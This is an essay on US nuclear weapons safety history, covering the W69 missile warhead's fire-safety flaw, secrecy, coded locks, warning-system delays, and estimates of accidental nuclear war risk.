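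Sandia also prepared an exhibit of weapon parts that engineers had burned or crushed in tests or recovered from accidents. It was called the "burned-board briefing", after a scorched circuit board. Heat can char the insulation in a board until it conducts electricity, so current may reach parts that the designers thought they had isolated. Graves saw the exhibit with Donald Cotter, a former Sandia manager who now held Walske's old job. Stevens heard that they reacted so angrily "that their comments defied reason". In the National Security Archive's account, officials took the briefing as a challenge to how they had managed the stockpile.

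The main response to Fowler's letter was another study, in which working groups from the armed services and the weapons laboratories reviewed the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976. Stevens thought their technical work was excellent, but nobody began modifying the weapons until 1984. In 1985, a presidential task group led by William Clark, a former national security adviser, found the delay "distressing" because the technical means had existed since 1973.

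The W69 was still on alert in February 1988, when Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a new body that coordinated the work of the Defense and Energy departments, to a briefing at Sandia. He received no reply. In March, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the problem with the under secretary of energy, who agreed that both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it. That July, a review panel led by a consultant, Gordon Moe, warned that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident was "unacceptably high". Welber wrote to the Energy Department again before he retired in 1989, but got no answer. His staff had drafted the letter to the under secretary, but Welber sent it to a less senior official to preserve good relations with him.

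The problem came to the attention of cabinet secretaries partly by luck. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and spent half a day at Sandia, where he heard Peurifoy's briefing. He asked whether the new secretary of energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Glenn was about to meet Watkins and said he would bring it up. Moe then returned under contract to brief Watkins and the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney.

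The missiles stayed on the bombers for another year. On 27 February 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told a House panel about their safety concerns, and that spring they answered questions about the W69 in the Senate. Between 23 and 29 May, *The Washington Post* ran six articles on the subject by R. Jeffrey Smith, one of which revealed that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert. Cheney took it off alert on 8 June. A joint safety study confirmed in July that the weapon was not safe enough, and in December Cheney permanently banned crews from loading it on alert bombers in peacetime.

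### Who did not know?

The people in charge of the weapons knew about the problem. By 1990 some 5,000 people had attended the burned-board briefing. The president could read about the W69 in *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy that was marked "not for public dissemination". The report described the W69 as the only weapon on bomber alert without an improved system for preventing a nuclear detonation. The departments also assured the president that they had no significant disagreements about safety, and that a new missile would replace the SRAM between 1993 and 1998.

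Secrecy kept the problem from people who lived near the bomber bases, from most independent scientists and probably from most members of Congress. They had reasons to object and no careers in the weapons programme to protect. As long as they didn't know about the problem, an official could ignore Peurifoy's invitation without having to explain himself to anyone.

The events of 1990 suggest that this mattered a great deal. People inside the government had understood the basic danger for more than fifteen years, and in May the Pentagon had just decided to accept it. It reversed that decision sixteen days after the first article appeared. Publicity alone does not explain the reversal. The Cold War was ending, which made a missile on alert less useful than it had been in 1980, a safety study was under way, and Cheney had already heard from Moe. Stevens dismissed the idea that the laboratory directors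 had settled the matter, and gave more weight to persistence, luck and a leak to the press. Without the leak, the missile might well have stayed on alert at least until the study was finished.

Secrecy also made it harder for insiders to share what they knew. In the late 1960s Marv Gustavson, a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, was due to join a government tour of nuclear sites in Europe. Officials refused him the necessary clearance and openly said this was because he kept arguing for stronger controls against unauthorised use. In the mid-1970s a Sandia engineer worked full-time helping the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the control of nuclear weapons, but Sandia never received the results.

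Once the Drell panel had published its findings, other experts could check them. Kidder pointed out that the panel's concern about the W88 applied equally to the W76, an older and far more numerous submarine warhead. He also questioned the panel's advice to rebuild the bombs and cruise missiles with fire-resistant pits, whose metal shells are meant to hold molten plutonium. He thought the government could reduce the need for this large project by banning peacetime flights with nuclear weapons and keeping the weapons away from busy runways. The Navy adopted a simple precaution that the panel had discussed, attaching warheads to Trident missiles only after the missiles were in their launch tubes, so that an accident during loading could not set the warheads off.

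Even the history of these disputes became secret. Stevens wrote his account so that people throughout the nuclear weapons programme could learn from it. He wanted the shorter of its two versions restricted as little as possible, but the Energy Department raised its classification. The National Security Archive requested that version in March 2014 and published it in November 2022, 21 years after Sandia printed it. Officials had cut much of the section on the Goldsboro crash, although the department had released two detailed reports on that crash the year before.

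This secrecy probably did practical harm. In 1990 the Drell panel worried that a new generation of officials did not fully understand what nuclear weapons could do, and it recommended about a month of training for them. A candid history of past mistakes would have helped, but many of the people who could have learned from it were not allowed to read it.

### Money, new weapons and divided authority

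Secrecy cannot explain why Sandia's own managers rejected the refit in February 1974, because they had all the relevant information. They expected new weapons to solve the problem, and the government took the same view for years. The programme for improving older weapons had a limited budget, which gave priority to producing new ones. Waiting for a replacement could make sense for a weapon that was about to retire. But the W69 would have stayed on alert for 24 years after Fowler's letter if it had remained there until its planned replacement was complete in 1998.

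Budgets also do not explain why the missile stayed on the bombers. Removing it required no new hardware, and the main drawback was reduced readiness. The Air Force had already removed unmodified B28 bombs from alert for safety reasons, so it could take such a step when it chose to.

Divided responsibility better explains the delays. The Defense and Energy departments shared responsibility for weapons safety so that each could check the other. But the Energy Department's senior weapons post was vacant or filled by acting officials for more than three years before October 1990. The Pentagon official with the corresponding job reported to the secretary through three layers of management and was also responsible for chemical and biological weapons. Two of the three members of the Nuclear Weapons Council came from the Defense Department. A one-star admiral chaired the council's safety committee,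 whose members included two-star officers, and the Drell panel worried that pressing a safety concern might endanger the admiral's career.

Some dangers were unknown to everyone until the late 1980s, when computers became fast enough to simulate an accidental detonation realistically in three dimensions. The simulations showed that some warheads were more likely to produce an accidental nuclear explosion than their designers had believed. In 1974, less secrecy could have revealed what Sandia already knew about fires, but not this risk.

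The nuclear artillery shells are the best evidence that officials could fix a secret flaw quickly. The government modified some of them soon after discovering a serious problem, and the Drell panel called the response exemplary. The panel discussed individual weapons only in a classified section, so the public did not learn exactly what was wrong.

An earlier flaw in the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile had a similar outcome. A safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could make the missile fly by tampering with the metal shields around certain circuits. Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Navy's proposed changes were not enough. Walske supported him, and the Navy eventually made changes that cost millions of dollars.

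Shay had Walske's support, while Peurifoy spent years writing to officials who did not want to act. Secrecy did little harm when someone with authority took a warning seriously, but otherwise it ruled out telling outsiders, which was the best remaining way to force a decision.

### A known flaw at Chernobyl

The Soviet Union had a comparable case in its civilian nuclear industry. The RBMK, the type of reactor used at the Chernobyl power station, had a flaw in its control rods. These rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core should slow the reaction. But each rod had a section of graphite below the absorbing part. When operators reinserted a rod they had pulled all the way out, the graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power there could rise for a few seconds.

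Engineers noticed the effect in 1983 while testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told the other plants that they intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but they never did. On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button with most of the rods almost fully withdrawn. The power surged and the reactor exploded. Soviet officials initially put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency gave much more weight to the design and concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.

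Secrecy kept information about the W69 from outsiders who might have demanded a repair. At Chernobyl, it also kept the operators from knowing that the emergency shutdown system could briefly increase the reactor's power. As with the W69, secrecy was only part of the failure. The designers had alerted the other plants but neglected to follow up, apparently because few people expected the dangerous conditions to arise.

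### What secrecy protected

There were good reasons to keep many details secret. In 1961 Stevens helped to write a report on how to prevent accidental and unauthorised detonations. He realised that military manuals and training were so thorough that they might teach a saboteur to set off a weapon. He recommended giving the manuals to fewer people and leaving out unnecessary details. Other safeguards, such as coded locks and the rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, are much weaker against someone who knows exactly how the weapon works.

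The Polaris flaw is an even clearer example, because announcing it before the Navy had modified the missiles would have told disaffected sailors which shields to tamper with. Publishing details of a warhead's weaknesses could also help another country design its own weapons, or help an enemy find a way to disable American ones.

But outsiders could have asked why the W69 was still on alert without knowing such details. They only needed to know that the warhead failed the 1968 standards and that the laboratory responsible for its electrical safety had been objecting for years. Kidder later gave Congress a letter grade for each warhead without explaining how to make any of them explode. Even a grade could help a saboteur by identifying the weakest weapons. For the W69, though, this risk was probably small compared with the benefit of removing the warhead from the bombers, because a saboteur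 would still have had to reach a heavily guarded aircraft.

### Red teams and the burden of proof

The Drell panel tried to create critics within the classified world who would be harder to ignore, without proposing to make weapon designs public. It wanted each weapon to have a *red team*, a group of experts who would look for dangers the designers had missed. Nobody could serve on the red team for a weapon they were helping to develop. The team could take unresolved disputes with the designers to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, to the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also wanted an independent advisory committee that reported to both secretaries, and direct access for the directors of the weapons laboratories. Under these rules, an acting official could not have blocked Sandia's warnings by failing to answer a letter.

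The panel's other remedy was to put the burden of proof on those who said a weapon was safe. Sandia's main argument about the W69 warhead was that nobody could predict how its electrical parts would behave in a fire. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons, helped commission the 1989 safety study and insisted that it estimate specific probabilities. The critics could not calculate a precise chance of an explosion for parts they considered unpredictable. Under the panel's rule, that same uncertainty would have been a reason to take the missile off alert.

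Engineers cannot test enough weapons in enough accidents to confirm the rule's 1 in a million risk. Drell and colleagues acknowledged this and wanted designers to find the largest dangers and remove them with better technology. Tests in which a strong link survives repeated fires and crushing are more convincing than a low risk estimate based on guesses about old switches.

Red teams and advisory committees still depend on senior officials who pay attention. The Nuclear Weapons Council set up its safety committee in 1989 on Moe's recommendation. Stevens found from the attendance lists that the departments sent increasingly junior people to its meetings. In 1994 the council merged it with another committee for efficiency, although one of its original members, Richard Hahn of the Energy Department, objected that this would cripple the work on weapon safety.

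## Did the arms race outrun the systems meant to control it?

The W69 warhead entered service before engineers had developed the safety devices it needed. The United States may have made the same mistake on a larger scale, putting whole forces on duty before it could reliably control them. An arms race outruns its controls when a country fields a weapon, or adopts a plan for using it, before the necessary locks, computers, communications and procedures are ready. Late controls alone don't show that the race was to blame, because government projects also run late when no rival is involved. There should also be evidence that the country chose the weapon's date, or diverted money and attention from the controls, because it feared its rival.

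The controls had to work much faster as the arms race went on. In the late 1940s, Strategic Air Command planned on taking 45 days to go to war, but by the early 1960s it had 15 minutes, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history written for the Pentagon (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975).

### A race against missiles that did not exist

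In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. It launched two satellites within months, and in February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were mass-producing the missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, although nobody had found a missile base. Americans called the expected Soviet lead the *missile gap*. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the main intelligence estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

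| Date | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

Even the low end of the joint estimate for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, the analysts had assumed it would deploy the missile in large numbers. The SS-6 was reliable but huge, and its extremely cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

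Analysts found little evidence of a large Soviet missile force, which was a clue that it might not exist. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles might take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force concluded that the search was missing the missiles. Soviet secrecy made this difficult to disprove, because analysts couldn't easily tell a hidden force from a nonexistent one.

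The search for the missiles also backfired. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, which ended the flights over Soviet territory. The intelligence estimate published that August carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy predicted 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted 700. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents suited each service's short-term interests.

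Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, largely settled the matter in 1961. That September a new estimate, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, which proved correct. The Air Force dissented again and put the current number at about 50. The same estimate put Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe, so the threat to America's allies was still real.

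By then the United States had already responded. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production. At the end of 1963, Strategic Air Command had 426 ICBMs on alert, more than four times the number of Soviet launchers that summer. The false estimate cannot explain the whole build-up, because the United States kept adding Minuteman missiles until it had 1,000, long after it had corrected the mistake. Kennedy's officials wanted a force that could survive a first strike whatever the Soviet total was, and the Air Force was pressing for a much larger one. But belief in a missile gap made any delay look dangerous, including a delay to work out how to control the new weapons.

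### Computers that fell behind the war plan

NORAD, the command that watched for a missile attack, moved into its mountain headquarters in 1966 and immediately began planning better computers. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the Air Force began the upgrade in 1968 and meant to have it ready in 1976, but by 1981 the date had slipped to November of that year. The Air Force's inspector general put the extra cost at $80 million to $100 million.

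The auditors blamed two management decisions. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered NORAD to use the standard computers that other military headquarters were getting. These machines were poorly suited to processing warning data as it arrived. NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning and spent almost a quarter of its software budget making the standard programs run fast enough. The Air Force also split the work among eight contractors and four contract offices, with only one office at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times for the programme's managers to move to Colorado, without success.

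The official accounts give different dates for when the system came on line. Hart and Goldwater gave 1979, and the auditors gave 1981. Both are probably right, because the auditors were counting to the end of testing. The auditors also compared the upgrade's timetable with that of a typical upgrade.

| Stage | Typical upgrade | NORAD's upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Request to signed contract | 34 months | 34 months |
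| Contract to working equipment | 24 months | 95 months |
| Testing | 6 months | 26 months |
| Total | 64 months | 155 months |

The equipment had started working in about September 1979, if testing was to finish 26 months later, in November 1981. The false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 therefore came during the test period. NORAD had no separate place to test new software, so it used the live system. It built a separate $16 million test centre only after simulated data had appeared on the warning screens.

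The United States added the launch-under-attack option to its war plan about a month after the new equipment began working. A president's decision to fire would therefore rest partly on computers that still had two years of testing ahead. This is the clearest American example of a war plan getting ahead of the systems meant to control it. The change required no new weapon, and officials could have delayed the option until the computers passed their tests.

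The problems continued after the upgrade. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of the General Accounting Office, told Congress that NORAD was still running the unsuitable computers four years after the Joint Chiefs had released it from having to use them. The Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987 and now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. False reports were still occurring. NORAD's computers also processed data differently from those at the other three command posts, so officers might reach different assessments of the same attack. Engineers had known about these differences since 1980 and had removed about half of them. The remaining differences were a serious weakness because officers had caught the false warnings partly by comparing their displays.

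NORAD had installed a backup route for warning data, so a failure in the communications computers would no longer bring down the whole system. It was also about to finish a power supply that would keep the computers running in a blackout. Until then, a power cut could shut them down for five or six minutes, about as long as it had taken officers to dismiss the false warning of November 1979.

### Locks that came after the weapons

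During the 1950s the United States sent thousands of nuclear weapons to Europe to offset the larger Soviet army, and it trained allied crews to use some of them. American soldiers were supposed to keep the weapons until the president released them. When members of Congress toured the bases late in 1960, they found allied aircraft ready to fly with American bombs aboard, guarded by a single American sentry. Earlier presidents had insisted on keeping nuclear weapons in civilian hands, but according to Wainstein and colleagues, civilian custody gave way "with surprising speed" to military needs and the growing Soviet threat.

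A permissive action link, or coded lock, was a much better barrier than one sentry. The National Security Archive reports that engineers at the Sandia laboratory recommended coded controls in October 1961. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. The first American nuclear weapons had arrived there in the mid-1950s, so they had gone without locks for several years. Engineers produced the first locks fairly quickly once the government wanted them, which suggests that priorities caused the delay more than technology did.

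Many officers disliked the locks because they could block a valid order. Some also thought the locks implied that the military could not be trusted. The Navy was willing to have a ship's commander hold back a removable part of certain weapons until it was time to fire. Stevens wrote that such a step was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would make them slower to launch. A submarine that needed a code from the shore would also be unable to fire its missiles if an attack had destroyed the transmitter.

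One control did arrive in time. Stevens feared that the Army's plans for the Pershing II, a missile bound for Europe in the 1980s, could allow a deliberate unauthorised launch. He was concerned partly about a computerised exercise in which the countdown ran until one second before takeoff, and he formally dissented from the plan. John Wagner, an Army captain who had worked at Sandia, then found a solution that satisfied both sides, a safety device in the missile's first stage that would release only on a coded signal.

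Installing a lock did not guarantee that anyone would use it properly. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros. By his account, the launch checklist told crews to make sure the dials showed only zeros, and this continued until 1977. He thought the command was much more worried about a lock delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. McNamara, who had pushed for the locks, told Blair he was shocked.

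The Air Force denied this in a written reply to Congress that became public in 2014, stating that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile. That denial covers only one code, and any other would have been equally useless if every crew knew it. Blair, though, was relying largely on his memory of procedures from three decades earlier. Even if he was right, one rogue officer could not have started a war, since a launch still needed two officers in a capsule to turn their keys together and normally a second capsule to agree. But the zeros would have removed the only barrier that conspiring crew members could not overcome.

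### Who could fire if the president was dead?

Locks that make it harder to fire nuclear weapons without the president's order also make it easier for an enemy to disarm the country by killing the president. A few warheads on Washington might prevent retaliation, which hundreds aimed at missile silos could not do. One remedy was *pre-delegation*, giving commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

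In their secret official history, Wainstein and colleagues describe presidents as determined to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves and reluctant to delegate it. They write that officials studied the question repeatedly in the 1960s "without apparent resolution". Documents released in the 1990s and later show that President Eisenhower had already delegated the decision for some emergencies. He approved the principle in 1957 and detailed instructions for senior commanders in 1959. The commanders could retaliate on their own authority if nuclear weapons had struck the United States and there was no time or no way to reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place and Johnson renewed them. Wainstein and colleagues either did not know about the delegation or could not write about it.

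Pre-delegation made an attack on Washington less tempting, but its main drawback was that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. The instructions added to the danger. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that if he died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was an accident. The United States had been building a more flexible war plan for seven years, but these orders had not kept up with it. Johnson approved a more limited version.

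Soviet leaders had the same fear and relied more on automation to address it. In the 1980s they built *Perimeter* to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed them. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If the system lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire special rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The United States had its own rockets for broadcasting orders, but people had to decide to send the orders. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left so much to automation and to so few people.

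Some former Soviet officers have defended Perimeter as a safeguard. A leader who saw an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leader died. This argument is reasonable, and the system would have made a false warning like Petrov's less dangerous. But the officers in the bunker would have had to judge what had happened with almost no information, and a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might also have met the conditions for launch. Secrecy also wasted much of the system's value, because it could not deter an American strike on the leadership if Americans did not know about it. How Perimeter developed, and how far its operators could refuse to launch, will remain uncertain until Russia declassifies the records.

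### Racing or ordinary mismanagement?

Hart and Goldwater blamed the state of the warning system on a 1965 law on buying government computers, rather than on the arms race. The law required separate approvals for the need, the budget and the purchase. The same rules covered payroll computers, and a typical upgrade of a warning system took five to seven years. Approvals for the new test centre would normally have taken 12 to 18 months, but they took less than two months once senior officials treated them as urgent. The senators also found that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for missile warning, largely because it had been part of the same command as the bomber defences that Congress and the Air Force were cutting back. They thought divided command was bad for management in the long run, but found no evidence that it had contributed to the false warnings of June 1980.

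The auditors agreed that management had delayed the project, but not that the law had. They were writing for Jack Brooks, the congressman who had sponsored the law, so they may have been reluctant to blame it. But their timetable supports them. NORAD signed its contract after 34 months, exactly the usual time, and the delays came afterwards. The law may still have slowed other projects.

Neither explanation requires an arms race. If anything, a country preoccupied with Soviet missiles should have been eager to pay for good warning computers. Wainstein and colleagues do find signs that weapons took priority over controls. In the early years the Air Force concentrated on building bombers and bases, and a proper command system "seemed secondary". Later, senior leaders paid attention to controls mostly when the Soviet Union did something alarming. Their interest faded in the mid-1960s, after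 the missile gap had proved a myth, the Cuban crisis had ended well and the war in Vietnam had begun to occupy them. So fear of the Soviet Union sometimes sped up work on controls, and without it the United States would probably not have built its warning radars and satellites.

Many controls caught up with the arms race. For most of the 1950s, different commands planned their nuclear strikes separately and struggled to coordinate them. A joint staff took over the targeting in 1960. Other problems stayed unsolved because the threat kept changing. Some command systems were nearly obsolete before they entered service, and Wainstein and colleagues concluded that spending more never seemed to make it more certain that leaders could control their forces after an attack. Poor communications during crises over two American intelligence ships, the *Liberty* in 1967 and the *Pueblo* in 1968, also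 led officials to doubt the whole system.

Bad management delayed the computers, as it does in peaceful projects, but competition with the Soviet Union explains why the United States went ahead with alert forces and quick launch plans before the computers were ready.

### Controls the rivals shared

Some controls required the two sides to cooperate. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to send, translate and decode, and the two governments sometimes broadcast their positions over the radio to save time. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct link, the *hotline*, which carried typed messages because text left less room for misunderstanding than a hurried conversation through interpreters. By then, the Soviet Union had been able to strike American cities with missiles for about three years.

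In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to keep improving its own safeguards and to tell the other at once about an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, or about unidentified objects on its warning screens if these could create a risk of war. Each also promised to announce any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. This rule probably did not cover the Soviet missiles that caused an American alarm in March 1980, because they came down on Soviet territory. In 1988 the two governments agreed to give notice of every launch of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

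Helping a rival build better safeguards is harder than sending it messages. A country has reason to want its rival's weapons safe from accident and theft, but a safety device can reveal how a warhead works, and it may make the rival confident enough to keep more weapons ready. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States gave such help. It compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century.

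Ding found that sharing the technology depended heavily on how complex it was. The basic idea of the early coded lock was simple enough that American officials could describe it in public in 1962, partly so that the Soviets would hear, without revealing anything about the warhead behind it. Later locks were built deep into the weapon, so helping another country install one would mean discussing the designs of both countries' warheads. Engineers would also have to work side by side, because much of the necessary skill is not written down.

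That kind of cooperation required trust between the experts. American and Russian weapons scientists had built that trust by working together for years, and in the 1990s they shared fairly advanced methods. Chinese and American scientists had begun to build it, but their exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese spying, and the United States did not share its locks. Pakistan received simpler help with guarding its weapons. The United States was the donor in all four cases, and trust among scientists tends to rise and fall with relations between governments, so these cases cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The early Soviet case suggests that good relations between governments were not always necessary, because the United States shared the idea just after the two countries had come close to war.

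RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to argue that contact between experts now could make cooperation on AI safety possible later. It suggests working on topics such as incident reporting and avoiding technical help, which might also improve China's AI. Even this limited contact is hard to keep up. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-China talks on nuclear security (2026). In July 2026, non-government experts from the two countries met instead, at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

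## When does a security measure raise the total risk?

Launch on warning, airborne alert and secrecy were all dangerous, but they also made it harder for an enemy to attack. To decide whether such a measure was a mistake, officials had to compare the danger it added with the danger it removed.

### Adding up both risks

When both risks are small, the total risk of nuclear war in a year is roughly the risk of a deliberate attack plus the risk of a war that starts by accident or mistake. A security measure makes a country safer only if it lowers the risk of attack by more than it raises the risk of accidental war.

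Launch on warning is one example, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the yearly risk of a deliberate attack is 0.10 percent without launch on warning and 0.08 percent with it, because an enemy would expect to hit empty silos. Suppose also that the warning system produces two serious false alarms a year, and that a false alarm can cause a launch only if launch on warning is an option. Whether launch on warning raises the total risk then depends on how likely each false alarm is to cause a launch.

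| Policy | Risk of attack | Risk of mistaken launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch on warning | 0.10% | 0 | 0.10% |
| Launch on warning, 1 in 20,000 per alarm | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Launch on warning, 1 in 10,000 per alarm | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| Launch on warning, 1 in 5,000 per alarm | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.12% |

The policy breaks even at 1 in 10,000, which is the reduction in the risk of attack (0.02 percent) divided by the number of false alarms a year. At 1 in 5,000, the total risk is a fifth higher than before, even though the risk of attack is a fifth lower.

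The 1 in 10,000 figure averages over quiet and tense times. Suppose the superpowers spend one day in 1,000 in a severe crisis, and officers correctly dismiss every false alarm on the other 999 days. Launch on warning would then break even if a false alarm during a crisis had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a launch. The policy could therefore be unsafe even if no false alarm on an ordinary day would start a war.

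A full comparison also has to multiply the probability of each event by the harm it would do, since a crash that scatters plutonium over a village is much less bad than a war. It should include the rival's mistakes too. If American plans for quick launch lead Soviet commanders to shorten their own decision time, the extra chance of a mistaken Soviet launch counts toward the total risk, although no American can control it.

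### When accidents are the larger danger

Risk is *accident-dominated* when most of the expected harm comes from accidents and mistakes rather than an enemy's deliberate act. A country whose risk is accident-dominated may still be right to keep its security measures. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, write that the best alert level "depends on the relative probabilities" of a deliberate attack and an accidental launch. Strictly speaking, it depends on how much the alert level changes each probability. The invented countries below show the difference.

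| Country | Risk of attack, before and after the measure | Risk of accident, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents dominate | 0.10%, then 0.05% | 1.00%, then 1.01% | 1.10%, then 1.06% |
| Attack dominates | 1.00%, then 0.99% | 0.10%, then 0.15% | 1.10%, then 1.14% |

The measure is worthwhile in the country where accidents are ten times as likely as an attack, because it barely affects accidents, but it does more harm than good in the country where an attack is the main danger.

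If most of the risk comes from accidents, that still limits how much a security measure can achieve. In the first country, even a perfect defence could remove only the 0.10 percent risk of attack. A measure that made every kind of accident a tenth more likely would add 0.10 percentage points, cancelling that gain. Such a country should therefore be wary of measures that increase all kinds of accident, such as a general rush to deploy new weapons, but it can still gain from hiding or burying the weapons it has.

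A measure's benefit can also shrink while its danger stays the same, as happened with airborne alert once the United States had hundreds of missiles in silos. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) similarly argues that missiles on high alert today raise the risk of a mistaken attack "with no appreciable benefits to national security". If that is true, even a small increase in that risk is reason enough to reject the policy, without comparing it to the danger the policy is meant to prevent. Defenders of high alert mostly dispute the claim that it has no benefit.

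### Estimates of war by mistake

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war from real data instead of invented numbers. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) combined a mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's false alarm data. It concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning in a long crisis, there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

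A simplified calculation shows how much such a result depends on the time available. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible missile threats. The midpoint, 149, is about 12 in a 30-day crisis. The calculation assumes that officers need 3.5 minutes on average to explain an alarm, a figure that later researchers based partly on this work. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5).

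| Minutes available | Chance that one alarm is still unexplained | Chance of at least one among 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 96% |
| 10 | 6% | 51% |
| 15 | 1.4% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4% |

An unexplained alarm would not necessarily lead to war, however, because a president might decide to wait. Wallace and colleagues also did not estimate how often a severe crisis would occur, so converting their 50 percent figure into a yearly risk requires further assumptions.

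*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) supplied those assumptions. The researchers drew a *fault tree*, a diagram of the events that must coincide for a system to fail. A mistaken war requires a serious false alarm, officers who take it to the country's leader, and a leader who orders a launch. The researchers multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the paths for quiet times and crises. They assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would most likely occur once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. Since they did not know the true inputs, they drew each one from a range of plausible values and repeated the calculation 10,000 times.

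| Assumption about leaders | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might launch in quiet times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a warning, because Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered it. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase with the launch codes, but he did not launch.

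The researchers' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) shows how they dealt with this shortage of cases. They treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on the cases they had. After *n* cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). The estimate is therefore 1 in 3 for quiet times, which had one case, and 1 in 2 for crises, which had none. These high numbers mostly reflect a lack of data, because the method would have given the same answers if every leader had secretly resolved never to launch.

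Other inputs are doubtful. The false-alarm data were thirty years old, because NORAD had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s, and the researchers assumed that Russian systems worked much like American ones. They thought some inputs were probably too high, but that they might have missed ways for the system to fail. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and general trends than to specific values.

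Nearly all of the risk in these estimates comes from countries being ready to fire before an attack lands, which makes the estimates useful for judging launch on warning. At the median, that readiness adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk a year, so to be worthwhile it would have to reduce the risk of a deliberate attack by at least as much. At the bottom of the 90 percent range, it adds only 0.02 points, the same as the benefit assumed in the first example. The published range therefore includes values at which launch on warning adds far more risk than it removes and values at which it could be reasonable.

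Barrett and colleagues also tested two remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time. If both secretly took their missiles off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 percent. These estimates don't include the risk of intentional war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the researchers worked, cautioned that someone should first study how the changes would affect that risk.

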